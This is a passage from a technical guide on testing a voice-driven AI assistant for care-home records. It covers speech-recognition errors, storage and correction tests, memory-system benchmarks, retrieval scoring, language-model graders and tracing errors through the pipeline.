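Chang and colleagues tested eleven language models on clean transcripts, without any training for the task. They then ran one of them, GPT-4o-mini, on the output of five speech recognisers. The table shows some of the results.

| Parser | Input | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Clean transcripts | 0.69 | 0.25 |
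| GPT-5.1 | Clean transcripts | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Clean transcripts | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Output of Whisper large | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Output of wav2vec2 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

On clean transcripts, Gemini 3 Flash had the best risk score, with GPT-5.1 almost level. GPT-5.1 had the best strict score, getting every critical detail right in 42% of messages, compared with 25% for Gemini 3 Flash. The strict score is more relevant for a system that acts without review.

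With speech input, the risk score never exceeded 0.07 and the strict score was 0.00 for all five recognisers. GPT-4o-mini's F1 for identifying the action fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 with Whisper large, so a tester who scored only the action would have missed the collapse in the other two scores.

### How far the air traffic result carries

Chang and colleagues conclude that tests on text alone substantially overestimate reliability in real use. Their case that such tests overestimate reliability is convincing, but the size of the overestimate may differ in other pipelines.

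The weights come from one survey of five people who worked at a different airport from the one in the recordings, and Chang and colleagues didn't test how other weights would change the results. These weaknesses affect the risk scores but hardly affect the strict scores, which use only the list of critical slots. Even the best strict score on clean text, 0.42, is far too low for unsupervised use.

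The voice test is weaker evidence. GPT-4o-mini already got 84% of messages wrong by the strict measure on clean text, so the test can't show how much accuracy a better parser would lose on speech. The parser also received each message alone, without a list of the aircraft on the ground, which could have helped it repair a garbled callsign.

The recognisers had no training on air traffic speech either. Chang and colleagues don't report the word error rates, but another test suggests they may have been very high. In *Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025), an unadapted Whisper large model got about 52% of words wrong on cockpit speech, and 68% before the researchers standardised the formatting. Formatting may also have lowered the Changi scores, because a slot counted as right only if more than 90% of its words matched. Adaptation can greatly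 reduce errors. In *Adapting Automatic Speech Recognition for Accented Air Traffic Control Communications* (2025), Wee, Wong and colleagues trained Whisper on Southeast Asian-accented air traffic speech, and the model got 9.8% of words wrong on their own recordings.

A later pipeline, described in *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026), combined several of these improvements: a Whisper model adapted to air traffic speech, a newer parser and a step that matches callsigns against aircraft known to be nearby. In three hours of traffic at a US airport, it found 11 of 12 breaches of procedure and raised three false alarms, for an F1 of 0.85. With only 12 breaches, the 95% Wilson interval for recall is 65% to 99%. Finding breaches is a different task from getting every slot right, so 0.85 can't be compared directly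 with 0.07. The choice of parser clearly mattered, since the same pipeline scored between 0.36 and 0.67 with four other parser set-ups. One of these was the same parser model with its step-by-step reasoning switched on, which lowered its score to 0.67.

A care home could copy the callsign step by matching names against its list of residents. This would correct many misheard names, but it could also replace a garbled name with that of a resident the carer never mentioned. The tester needs to count how many names the matching corrects and how many it assigns to the wrong person.

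## Testing storage

If the parser links a note to the wrong resident, the mistake does little harm until the database stores it. The record may then last for months, and every carer who asks about that resident may hear it. A carer might question an odd dose that a colleague mentions in passing, but a row with a name, a time and an amount looks as if somebody has checked it. Liu and Zhao (2026) point out in *Memory Is a Derivation* that a language model may also treat a stored statement as an established fact instead of going back to the conversation it came from.

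Any database can lose a write, save only part of it or save it twice. It can also use the wrong resident's key or the wrong time zone, or let two people overwrite each other's changes. Other faults arise only when a language model chooses what to store, merges similar records or rewrites old ones. For example, a model might turn "the GP may stop the lactulose" into "the GP has stopped the lactulose". A program can check for most of the ordinary faults by comparing rows. To catch a model's mistakes, someone has to compare many records with what the carer said, because the model may not make the same mistake every time.

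### Six tests and their rules

The tester can run these tests in order, using the parser's output as the reference for what the database should hold.

| Test | Rule | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Write a record, then read it back | Every field matches the parser's output | A 14:00 reminder comes back as 13:00 |
| Send the same request twice | One request leaves one row | Mrs Patel seems to have had 30 ml instead of 15 |
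| Correct a fact | Only the new value counts as current | The assistant still answers "fifty millilitres" |
| Delete a record | The assistant can no longer find or use it | The row has gone, but its reminder still sounds |
| Interrupt a write | Either all of it takes effect or none of it | The note exists, but the reminder doesn't |
| Store notes for residents with similar names | No record moves from one resident to another | Amina Ali's tablet appears under Fatima Ali |

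For the first test, the tester should restart the assistant before reading the row. Otherwise, the values may come from a temporary copy that never reached the database. Tests run only in winter can miss time-zone faults, because British clocks then match Coordinated Universal Time (UTC). A database that stores times in UTC and does not convert them back will pass in January but return times an hour out in July. The test dates should cover both seasons and the night in October when the clocks go back and 1:30 a.m. occurs twice.

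When a device resends a note after a network fault, the database should match the interaction identifier and keep one row. It shouldn't identify duplicates by their wording, since a resident can have the same medicine twice in a day. The test therefore also needs two separate notes with identical wording, which should produce two rows.

To test interruptions, the tester stops the program at each step of saving a note that contains both a record and a reminder, then restarts it. If nothing was saved, the assistant has to tell the carer. In a related test, one carer marks a tablet "refused" at the same moment as another corrects the time on the same record. If each device saves the whole row, the second save overwrites the first carer's change. Both changes should survive, or the second carer should get a warning. This fault depends on timing, so a single run can miss it.

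Deleting a record must also remove it from the search index, the calendar and any summary that includes it. A home may have to keep care records for a fixed period. In that case, "delete" means hiding the record from the assistant, and the tester checks that no question brings it back. After every test, the tester should also compare the whole database with a copy made beforehand to confirm that only the intended rows changed.

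### Corrections that don't take effect

Suppose a carer notices the wrong dose in Mrs Patel's record and says, "Correction, Mrs Patel had fifteen millilitres at nine." The rows should change like this:

| | Row | Resident | Statement | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8831 | R22 | Lactulose 50 ml at 09:00 | Current | N-0412 |
| After | 8831 | R22 | Lactulose 50 ml at 09:00 | Replaced by 8874 | N-0412 |
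| After | 8874 | R22 | Lactulose 15 ml at 09:00 | Current | N-0440 |

The old row stays as history, as in Jawaid and colleagues' memory assistant. If the database added the new row but left the old one marked as current, Mrs Patel would seem to have had 65 ml.

The assistant may ignore the status column even when the rows are correct. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) found this fault in Graphiti, a memory system (software that stores facts from conversations for a language model to use later). Graphiti marked 157 of 179 outdated facts as invalid, but its default search ignored the marks. The current fact came first for 35% of questions with the default search, compared with 83% when the search took the marks into account. A tester who looked only at the stored records would have missed most of the problem, so the correction test must end with an ordinary spoken question.

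Old versions of a record can mislead the assistant even when the right version comes first. In one of Murshed's comparisons, two set-ups ranked the same record first for each of 468 questions, but one also returned old versions further down. One language model answered 98% of the questions correctly without the old versions and 33% with them. When the records included their dates, it answered 98% correctly either way. A care assistant should therefore store a date with every fact and pass that date to the model that writes the answer.

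A system can fail to link a correction to the fact it corrects when the two use different names for the same person. In the same benchmark, a method that matched statements against a list of full names put the current fact first for 97% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for only 17% when later statements used short forms, such as a surname alone. Carers will call the same person "Mrs Ali", "Amina" and "room twelve", so the test has to include all three.

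A correction can also damage someone else's record. Murshed rebuilt ERASE, a published method in which a language model reviews the five stored facts closest to each new one. With the smaller of two models, the rebuilt version deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement hadn't mentioned. In a version of Mem0, another memory system, 62% of stored memories carried the identifier of a person or organisation other than the one in their text. Murshed couldn't explain why, and a check with six statements found nothing wrong. A care home that tests the system with only six notes could easily miss the same fault.

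Some corrections are only implied. If a carer says that Mrs Ali can no longer swallow tablets, her tablet reminders are out of date although nobody mentioned them. *STALE* (2026) reports that the best model scored only 55.2% on 400 scenarios in which new information undermines a stored fact. *PACMI* (2026) presents a method for tracing which records depend on a changed fact. The method made the stored records more accurate, but the difference in final answers was not statistically significant over 300 questions. Testers should therefore inspect dependent records directly, since errors in them may not show up in the answers.

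### HaluMem

Most tests of memory systems score only the final answer. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also scores the steps before that answer. The benchmark first appeared in November 2025 and was revised in January 2026.

HaluMem uses 20 invented users, each with a generated life history that includes changes of job, health and taste. Language models turned these histories into conversations with an assistant. The benchmark contains 14,948 annotated facts, called memory points, and 3,467 questions. Annotators checked 700 conversation sessions and judged 95.7% of the items correct, so a few of the reference outputs are probably wrong. HaluMem-Medium has about 160,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per user. HaluMem-Long keeps the same facts and questions but adds unrelated conversations to reach a million tokens per user.

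The reference output for the extraction stage is the list of facts that the system should store from a session. For the updating stage, it is a set of pairs, each with an old fact and its replacement. For the question answering stage, it is the right answer. The conversations also contain distractors, which are false statements by the assistant that the user doesn't confirm and the system shouldn't store. GPT-4o graded the output after each session.

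The table gives the results in per cent, with Medium before the slash and Long after it.

| System | Reference facts stored | Accuracy of what it stored | Updates right | Answers right | Answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 42.9 / 3.2 | 60.9 / 46.0 | 25.5 / 1.5 | 53.0 / 28.1 | 19.2 / 17.3 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 / 2.2 | 61.9 / 41.3 | 24.5 / 1.5 | 54.7 / 32.4 | 19.3 / 21.8 |
| Memobase | 14.6 / 6.2 | 32.3 / 25.6 | 5.2 / 4.1 | 35.3 / 33.6 | 30.0 / 29.5 |
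| MemOS | 74.1 / 81.9 | 59.6 / 43.8 | 62.1 / 65.3 | 67.2 / 64.4 | 15.2 / 16.6 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 / 53.0 | 60.8 / 29.7 | 16.4 / 17.0 | 54.1 / 53.8 | 22.2 / 22.2 |
| Zep | not measured | not measured | 47.3 / 37.4 | 55.5 / 50.2 | 21.9 / 22.5 |

The remaining answers were omissions, where the system lacked the information.

Many of the errors happened during storage, before anyone asked a question. On Medium, four of the five systems with extraction scores missed more than half of the reference facts. MemOS, the best of them, missed 26% of the facts and 37% of the updates. Almost all failed updates were omissions, and no system made a wrong update more than 1.2% of the time. But a missed update leaves the old value in place, which in a care home could be last week's dose. Chen and colleagues attribute most of the omissions to extraction, since a system can't update a fact that it never stored.

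MemOS achieved its high recall partly by storing a lot. On Long it made 99,462 entries and ignored only 29% of the distractors. A care home assistant with the same fault might mention a penicillin allergy that Mrs Ali doesn't have, get no reply from a busy carer, and record the allergy as a fact.

Mem0's results are the clearest sign that storage errors carry through to the answers. Between Medium and Long, the share of facts it stored fell from 43% to 3%, and the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 53% to 28%. It could still get 28% right with an almost empty store because 828 of the questions (24%) are about things that nobody mentioned, and a system that always said it didn't know would get those right.

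Later results on HaluMem-Medium fit this pattern less well. *MemReader* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a system that stored 97% of the facts and got 95% of the updates right, but only 57% of the answers. It ignored just 19% of the distractors by Chen and colleagues' definition, which may partly explain its low answer score. *DeltaMem* (2026) reports that another system, LightMem, got 7% of updates and 58% of answers right. The system in Zhao, Guo and colleagues' *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) got 56% of updates and 73% of answers right, which is fewer updates but more answers than MemOS. Good storage scores therefore don't guarantee good answers, and a system can get a respectable answer score despite very poor updating.

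The rankings call for some caution because Kang and colleagues used a different answering model and grader from Chen and colleagues, and both teams include staff of MemTensor, the company behind MemOS. The updating score also measures search as well as storage, because the grader saw only the ten records that the search returned for each update. A care-home tester can avoid this by reading the database directly, if the supplier allows it. Zep has no extraction scores because its interface offered no way to list everything it had stored from a session. A home should ask for a way to do this before it buys a system.

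### Original words and rewritten notes

A memory system can store what people said, or it can have a language model rewrite it as short facts or summaries. Wang (2026), in *Mnemon*, gives a theoretical reason to keep the original. Let H be the history of conversations, φ(H) the rewritten version, M the question with its recent context, and Y what the answer should contain. If I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

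I(Y; M, φ(H)) ≤ I(Y; M, H)

Rewriting a history for storage can lose information that a later question needs, and it can't add any. Keeping the original still doesn't guarantee better answers, because a model can read only part of a long history and the search may pick the wrong part.

In experiments, systems usually answer more accurately when they store the original text rather than facts extracted from it. *Fidelity Before Structure* (An, 2026) kept the search, answering model and grader the same and changed only what the system stored. On one set of conversations, the system answered 43.9% of questions correctly with the original text and 28.0% with extracted facts. On another, it answered 67.4% and 45.4%. In one of the paper's examples, a summary reduced a programmer's instruction to use type hints "everywhere" to a preference for type hints. Similarly, "no grapefruit with any of her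 tablets" could become "Mrs Ali avoids grapefruit".

Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, also found that original text did best with two of three search methods. With the third, plain keyword search, summaries scored slightly higher (63% against 59%).

Rewriting conversations as memories can introduce errors too. Liu and Zhao examined 400 memories written by two systems and found that between 17% and 21% had no adequate support in the earlier conversations, even after a wider search for evidence. Some recorded plans as completed events, which in a care record could hide a missed dose. Language models asked to screen the memories accepted between 59% and 89% of the unsupported ones, so a second model is a weak safeguard.

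Repeatedly rewriting stored notes can make a model perform worse. In Zhang, Lin and colleagues' *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), GPT-5.4 first solved all 19 puzzles in a set without notes. After it had repeatedly revised its notes using the correct solutions, it solved only about 54%. Notes written from all the solutions at once did not cause this drop. These notes held lessons about solving puzzles, and facts about residents may hold up better. *AtomMem* (2026) tested rewriting on facts from conversations. Answers were better with 301 rewrites made only where facts conflicted than with 959 broader ones.

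Structured notes can be easier to find than original text. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) compared systems on questions about scientific papers. On one of two collections, structured stores beat original text when the search relied on meaning alone, but adding keyword search removed the lead. Original text also led to fewer correct refusals in An's test, which matters in a care home. On 446 unanswerable questions, the system correctly declined only 6.5% of the time with original text and 15.0% with extracted facts.

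A care assistant can keep both the checked fields and the transcript, and An found no significant loss of accuracy from storing the two together. The assistant can then take doses from the checked fields, and a carer who doubts one can read the transcript. But the transcript may contain a recognition error that can only be found by listening to the audio, so the home should keep recordings for as long as its privacy rules allow and include them in the deletion test.

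## Testing retrieval and the answer built on it

A correctly stored record is no help if the search misses it or the language model misstates it. Suppose a GP prescribes amoxicillin for Mrs Ali's chest infection, and a carer asks the assistant, "Can Mrs Ali have amoxicillin?" One of her several thousand notes, from two years ago, reads "Came up in a rash after penicillin, not to have it again." Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the carer needs this note. The tester has to check whether the search finds it and, separately, whether the model's answer reports it accurately.

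### How the search ranks records

Keyword search looks for the question's words in each record. It gives every matching word a weight, higher for rare words than for common ones, and sorts the records by their total. BM25, the usual formula, also gives less credit for each repetition of a word and adjusts for the record's length. Keyword search works well for drug names and room numbers, but it can miss the penicillin note when the question is about amoxicillin, because the note doesn't contain that word.

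Embedding-based search uses a model that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The system computes an embedding for every record in advance and for each question as it arrives. It then ranks the records by the cosine similarity between their embeddings and the question's, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. This search can connect amoxicillin with penicillin, but it can also confuse two drugs that appear in similar sentences.

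Hybrid search runs both keyword and embedding search and merges the results, often by reciprocal rank fusion. A record at rank r in either list gets 1/(60 + r) points from that list, and its points are added together. The 60 is a customary constant. If the penicillin note comes first in the embedding search but the keyword search doesn't return it, it scores 1/61, or 0.016. A note about the amoxicillin delivery that comes twentieth in both lists scores 2/80, or 0.025, and ranks higher. Because merging can push down the one relevant record, the tester should score each method as well as the combination.

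Whatever the method, the search should cover only records with Mrs Ali's identifier. Otherwise another resident's allergy could end up in the answer.

### Recall and reciprocal rank

Suppose the search returns these five records:

| Rank | Record |
|---|---|
| 1 | GP prescribed amoxicillin for chest infection |
| 2 | Pharmacy delivered amoxicillin |
| 3 | Mrs Ali asked what the amoxicillin was for |
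| 4 | Came up in a rash after penicillin, not to have it again |
| 5 | Slept well, chest still rattly |

Recall at k is the share of all relevant records that appear in the first k results. If the allergy note is the only relevant record and appears fourth, recall at 3 is 0% and recall at 5 is 100%. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant record, here 1/4, or 0.25, and it is 0 if the search finds none. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of the reciprocal ranks over all questions. If the search ranks the right record first for a second question and second for a third, the mean is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3, or 0.58.

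If the annotators also mark the three amoxicillin notes as relevant, which would be reasonable since they are about the right drug, recall at 3 rises to 75% and the reciprocal rank rises to 1. But if the assistant passes only three records to the language model, the model still doesn't receive the allergy note. The main retrieval score in a safety case should therefore be recall of the critical record at k, where k is the number of records the model receives.

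Mean reciprocal rank can be misleading too. A search that puts the allergy note first for nine residents and misses it for the tenth scores 0.90. A search that puts it second every time scores 0.50, but is safer if the model reads the top three records.

*DUPAR* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports these scores side by side for a voice assistant that searches 1,890 passages. On 1,000 synthetic spoken questions, the version that transcribed the speech before searching had a recall of 67.7% at 1, 84.3% at 5 and 92.1% at 20, and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.75. If that version passed its top five passages to the model, the right one would be missing for about one question in six.

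### Hiding one critical record among routine ones

Questions that depend on an allergy belong in the set of dangerous cases, which the tester can build like this:

1. Fill a test database with months of routine notes for each resident.
2. Plant one critical record per resident, such as an allergy, a swallowing problem or a medicine the GP has stopped. Vary its age and wording.
3. Add records that could crowd it out, such as many notes about the same drug, or an old admission form that says "no known allergies".
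4. Ask questions that need the record without repeating its words.
5. Count how often it reaches the language model, then repeat the test with ten times as many routine notes.

Test questions should include the incidental details that people add to real ones. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) opens each test question about the video game Minecraft with a short scene. For 71.3% of the questions with no answer in the searchable pages, the search returned at least one passage about the scene. Similarly, the question "I've just given Mrs Ali her breakfast, can she have the amoxicillin?" may retrieve notes about breakfast.

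Their hybrid search put the right passage in the top five for 91.0% of the questions that had an answer. This figure is probably optimistic, because they had already dropped questions for which a similar search failed to find the answer in ten passages. A care-home tester should choose the planted records before running any search and keep every failure.

### Testing the answer on its own

To test the language model separately, the tester gives it the right records directly and checks whether the answer is correct, supported by the records and complete. Suppose the records show that Mrs Ali had one gram of paracetamol at eight and another at twelve, and a carer asks what she has had for pain.

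| Answer | Correct | Supported | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gram of paracetamol at eight and one at twelve | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One gram of paracetamol at eight | As far as it goes | Yes | No |
| One gram at eight and one at twelve, and the next is due at four | Perhaps | No | Yes |

The incomplete answer is probably the most dangerous, because it could lead the carer to give another dose too soon. An answer can also be supported by the stored record but wrong, as with Mrs Patel's "fifty millilitres".

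Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, scored each part of three-part questions separately when the reference material covered only some parts. Without an instruction to stay within the material, two small models made unsupported claims about 71% and 90% of the missing parts. Adding a one-sentence instruction to do so reduced this to 0% and 6%, although one model then withheld 7% of the answers it did have. The remaining errors were mostly exaggerations, such as turning "most programmes require 6.5" into a flat requirement of 6.5. A care assistant might similarly turn "usually manages her tablets with water" into "takes her tablets with water". This was a pilot with 30 cases written by one person, but the method is easy to copy.

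### When the records don't hold the answer

The tester should also remove the relevant record and ask the same question. Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on 300 questions about features added to Minecraft after the date of the searchable pages. On average, the models reported lacking the answer 17.1% of the time without a search and 56.4% with one. When they could request up to two further rounds of searching, the figure fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. Retrieving additional text that is only loosely related seems to make a model more likely to guess. The test allowed models to use their general knowledge, but a care assistant should not rely on it for facts about residents.

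Thakur and colleagues also counted it as an error when a model denied that something existed because the pages didn't mention it. One model said that copper horse armour, a recent addition, was not a recognised item and so gave no protection. Likewise, an assistant that finds no allergy note and answers "Mrs Ali has no allergies" is making a medical claim. The tester should mark that claim wrong unless a record supports it, even if it happens to be true.

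Tests also need a limit on how often the system refuses answerable questions. One model trained to abstain did so on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, found that telling small models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when a plausible wrong answer had replaced the correct one in the passage. The same would apply if the only relevant row contained a wrong dose, so this stage can't be relied on to catch errors made earlier.

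### The four combinations

Scoring the search and the answer together for each question gives four results:

| Search | Answer | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the allergy note | Warns about penicillin | Both stages worked |
| Finds the allergy note | "Yes, she can have it" | The model ignored or misread the note, so a better search won't help |
| Misses the allergy note | Warns about penicillin | A lucky guess, a habit of warning about every antibiotic, or another record that the annotators overlooked |
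| Misses the allergy note | "Yes, she can have it" | The search failed and the model didn't signal the gap |

If the search misses the allergy note, and the assistant says it found no allergy record and advises the carer to check the chart, the tester should record both a retrieval failure and a safe deferral.

A test that scores only the final answer would count lucky guesses as successes. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that the leading models of the time answered correctly in 35% to 62% of cases where the retrieved text was insufficient. Many of those answers came from the models' own knowledge, and some questions had only two possible answers. "What is Mrs Ali allergic to?" is a better test question than "Is Mrs Ali allergic to penicillin?" because it is harder to answer correctly by guessing.

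Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. A language model judged sufficiency correctly for 93% of 115 labelled examples, so a tester could use one to sort thousands of cases. But a sufficient context can still lead to a wrong answer. If the question is whether a patient can take amoxicillin, a GP's prescription for it looks sufficient to answer "yes", and nothing in the prescription shows that an allergy note is missing. To expose that failure, a tester has to plant an allergy note in the stored records and check whether the system retrieves it.

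### Why closeness in meaning is a weak score

Some testing tools embed the assistant's answer and the reference answer, and accept the assistant's if their cosine similarity is above a threshold. This mostly measures whether the two texts are about the same thing in similar words, which is useful for search but not for marking answers. For example, "Mrs Ali can have penicillin" and "Mrs Ali can't have penicillin" contradict each other, but both should turn up in a search for penicillin.

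Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a tool meant to raise an alarm when rewriting an instruction changed its meaning. It missed all 56 such changes. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the similarity at 0.96, far above the alarm threshold of 0.60. Changed quantities were among the worst cases. When Frias paired them with faithful rewordings, the changed quantity had the lower similarity in only 16% of pairs on one set of texts and 7% on another. A faithful rewording may change most of the words in an instruction, far more than the single word changed by a reversal or a new dose.

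Raising the threshold rejects good paraphrases before it catches the dangerous edits, so it doesn't solve the problem. A common answer-marking tool, at its default threshold of 0.8, accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the embedding model. The test sets were small, and one person labelled them. The best embedding models did much better when the amount of rewording was held constant, but real answers vary in wording, so a tester can't rely on that improvement. For a care assistant, a program should extract the critical fields from the answer and score each one by the same rules as the parser's output.

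### Language models as graders

Some answers are too varied for a program to check, so testers often ask another language model to grade them. That grader also needs testing. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 graders with human judgments. On one benchmark, the best grader agreed with people 84.9% of the time, but its chance-corrected agreement (kappa) was only 0.51. Two others gave nearly the same verdicts across repeated tests, yet strongly favoured answers based on the order in which they appeared.

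Edits with a known effect test graders more directly. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made small changes to claims and asked seven graders whether each claim went beyond its evidence. The graders kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits, as they should, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered the meaning. They changed it after only 21.0% of edits that removed a hedge such as "may". Mohammadi found this kind of exaggeration in answers, and Mohammadi's graders also had trouble detecting it. For one model under the one-sentence instruction, the measured share of answers with an added claim rose from 2% to 17% when a stronger grader marked the same responses.

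Omissions are even harder for graders to detect. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave graders pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Eight grader designs scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50%. Listing the facts and then checking the note for each one helped, but the better of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the incomplete notes. In a care-home test, a program can produce the list from the reference records, which removes one source of error.

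The grader must also see the evidence. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) planted errors such as a wrong patient or a tenfold dose in the work of AI agents that use health records. Graders that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and couldn't distinguish them from faulty runs with the same answer. When they also saw the agent's actions and the data returned by the record system, false alarms fell to about 7%, and they flagged those faulty runs 81 percentage points more often than the correct ones. Together, the graders and a program that checked fixed rules caught 97% of the planted errors. The rules covered much the same faults that Ghafouri planted, so unanticipated errors would probably escape more often. The grader with medical training did worse than its general-purpose counterpart and was the only one to miss potentially dangerous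 overdoses.

A tester can therefore check doses, names and times with a program and use a model grader for the rest. Before relying on the grader, the tester should change doses, drop negatives and remove facts in correct answers, then report how many of these errors the grader catches and how many unaltered correct answers it rejects. The grader should preferably come from a different model family than the assistant, since *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that related models can share blind spots.

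### Keeping the language model out of the query

Another way to limit wrong answers is to stop the language model from producing the facts at all. Wu (2026), in *Never the Number*, describes a system built this way for retail sales staff, who wanted figures from a database that they couldn't query themselves. For a care home, the design would work like this:

1. A language model interprets the question and fills in fields such as resident, type of record and period. It asks about anything missing.
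2. Fixed rules match the fields to a list of question templates that people have written in advance. If no template fits, the assistant declines and suggests similar questions that it can answer.
3. The assistant restates the question, for example, "Are you asking for every allergy recorded for Amina Ali in room twelve?", and the carer confirms it.
4. Ordinary code turns the template into a database query, always in the same way, and the database returns the result.
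5. The assistant puts the result into a sentence.

If the language model misunderstands the question, the carer can notice at the third step. If the model can't match the question to a template, the system refuses to answer rather than inventing a dose. Wu contrasts this design with systems that produce an answer and then estimate their confidence in it, because this design can refuse without such an estimate.

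The sales system ran for about two years with a few thousand templates, which shows that the design is practical. Wu, who led the work at Apple, gives no figures for accuracy, speed or use, so it is unclear how much safer the design is. Wu acknowledges that nobody has tested the central claim that users notice refusals but miss fluent wrong answers. The team didn't record how often the system answered, asked for more detail or declined. A language model that chose its own database tools eventually replaced the template system. It covered more questions and still left the arithmetic to the database, but it could again return a fluent wrong answer.

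The drawback is that the system can answer only questions that somebody has foreseen. Wu recommends the design where users take answers as fact, the same kinds of question keep recurring, and a wrong answer is worse than a refusal. Questions about doses and allergies in a care home meet all three conditions. An assistant could use ordinary retrieval for questions that don't, such as "How has Mrs Ali seemed this week?"

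Some errors would remain. A badly written template gives the same wrong answer every time, and the confirmation has the same weakness as a read-back. If a language model words the reply, it can drop a "not", so answers about allergies should use a fixed sentence. The query also returns only what the parser labelled as an allergy, so if the parser filed Mrs Ali's rash as a general note, the query will miss it every time. The planted-record test should therefore start with a spoken note as well as with a finished database row. It should also count how many of the carers' real questions the assistant declines.

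## Finding where an error began and how it spread

When the assistant tells a carer on the evening shift that Mrs Patel had fifty millilitres of lactulose, the fault could lie in any stage, and repairing the wrong stage won't help. The tester also needs to know about errors that never reached the carer, because some are still in the database.

### What can happen to an error at a hand-off

A later stage can repair an error, pass it on, amplify it or hide it.

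| | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | The recogniser writes "Mrs Pattle", and the parser matches it to Mrs Patel | The record is right |
| Passing on | The recogniser writes "fifty", and the parser extracts 50 ml | The record has one wrong field |
| Amplification | The recogniser mishears a surname, and the parser files the whole note under another resident | One resident's record lacks a dose and another's has one too many |
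| Hiding | The database holds 50 ml, but a colleague also recorded the correct dose and the answer uses that row | The answer is right, but the wrong row remains |

An end-to-end test can't show whether the pipeline repaired an error or hid it, because the carer hears the right answer either way. The tester also has to check the stored row.

A tester can measure how much damage recognition errors do by running each case twice, once with the recogniser's transcript and once with the reference transcript. *VākQA* (Akkiraju, Kolluru and colleagues, 2026) did this with 2,001 quiz questions in Telugu, an Indian language, taken from real speech in online videos. The recogniser got 30% of the words wrong. Gemini, Google's language model, answered both versions and then graded the answers from 1 to 5. Switching from the reference transcript to the recogniser's left the grade unchanged for 83.3% of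 the questions, lowered it for 11.9% and raised it for 4.8%.

About 238 answers got worse, although the average grade fell only from 3.63 to 3.40. In one case, the recogniser replaced the word for ringworm with an unrelated word that sounds similar, so "What causes ringworm?" became a nonsensical question about hunting, and the model answered "heat" instead of "fungus". The 83.3% figure overstates how many errors the model repaired, because it includes questions that the model got wrong both times.

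Akkiraju and colleagues also added a stage that translated the questions into English, and conclude that the errors compound. With one combination of recogniser and translator, recognition errors alone lowered the average by 0.23, translation alone by 0.89, and the two together by 1.12, exactly the sum. With the other three combinations, the joint loss was close to the sum or below it. The errors therefore added up, but there is little sign that translation amplified them.

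### Oracle substitution

Oracle substitution means replacing one stage's output with the reference output to see whether the final result comes right. For a wrong answer about Mrs Patel, the procedure is:

1. Restore a copy of the database as it was that evening and run the case again unchanged. If the answer varies, repeat every run below several times and compare failure rates.
2. Replace the recogniser's transcript with the reference transcript, and let all the later stages run normally.
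3. If the answer is still wrong, replace the parsed fields, then the stored row, then the retrieved records.
4. Stop at the first replacement that makes the answer right. The stage that produced the replaced output is at fault. If no replacement works, the fault is in the model that writes the answer, unless a reference output is itself wrong.

The table shows what the tester would see for five different faults.

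| Fault | Correct transcript | Correct fields | Correct row | Correct search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser writes "fifty" | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| The parser picks the wrong Mrs Patel | Wrong | Right | Right | Right |
| The database changes the time | Wrong | Wrong | Right | Right |
| The search misses the row | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Right |
| The model misstates the row | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

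This works well when there is only one fault. But suppose the recogniser wrongly writes the dose as "fifty" and the parser records 9 p.m. instead of 9 a.m. Supplying the correct transcript fixes the dose but not the time, so the whole answer is correct only when the tester replaces the parsed fields. A tester who scores only the whole answer would blame the parser and miss the recogniser's error. Scoring the dose and the time separately reveals both faults.

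Substitution also requires reference outputs that match what the earlier stages produced. If the recogniser splits one note into two, neither half corresponds to the reference row. *MetaRigor* (2026), which evaluates AI systems that combine the results of published studies, avoids a similar problem by testing the selection of studies separately. Otherwise, systems that selected different studies would need different reference outputs at every later stage.

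*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied errors in an assistant that remembers conversations containing text and images. The assistant writes a record of each turn, updates older records, retrieves the relevant ones and answers. With a small language model (4 billion parameters), it got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong. *MemDoctor* replaced each stage's output with a correct one to trace 394 of these errors to the stage where they began. Of those, 62% began before the answer stage: 34% in retrieval, 18% in writing and 10% in updating.

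The other 73 failures remain unexplained. Between 52% and 68% of all failures began before the answer stage, depending on how many of those 73 did. A developer who worked only on the answering model would therefore leave at least half of the failures in place. HaluMem's storage scores also suggested problems before the answer stage.

### Error injection

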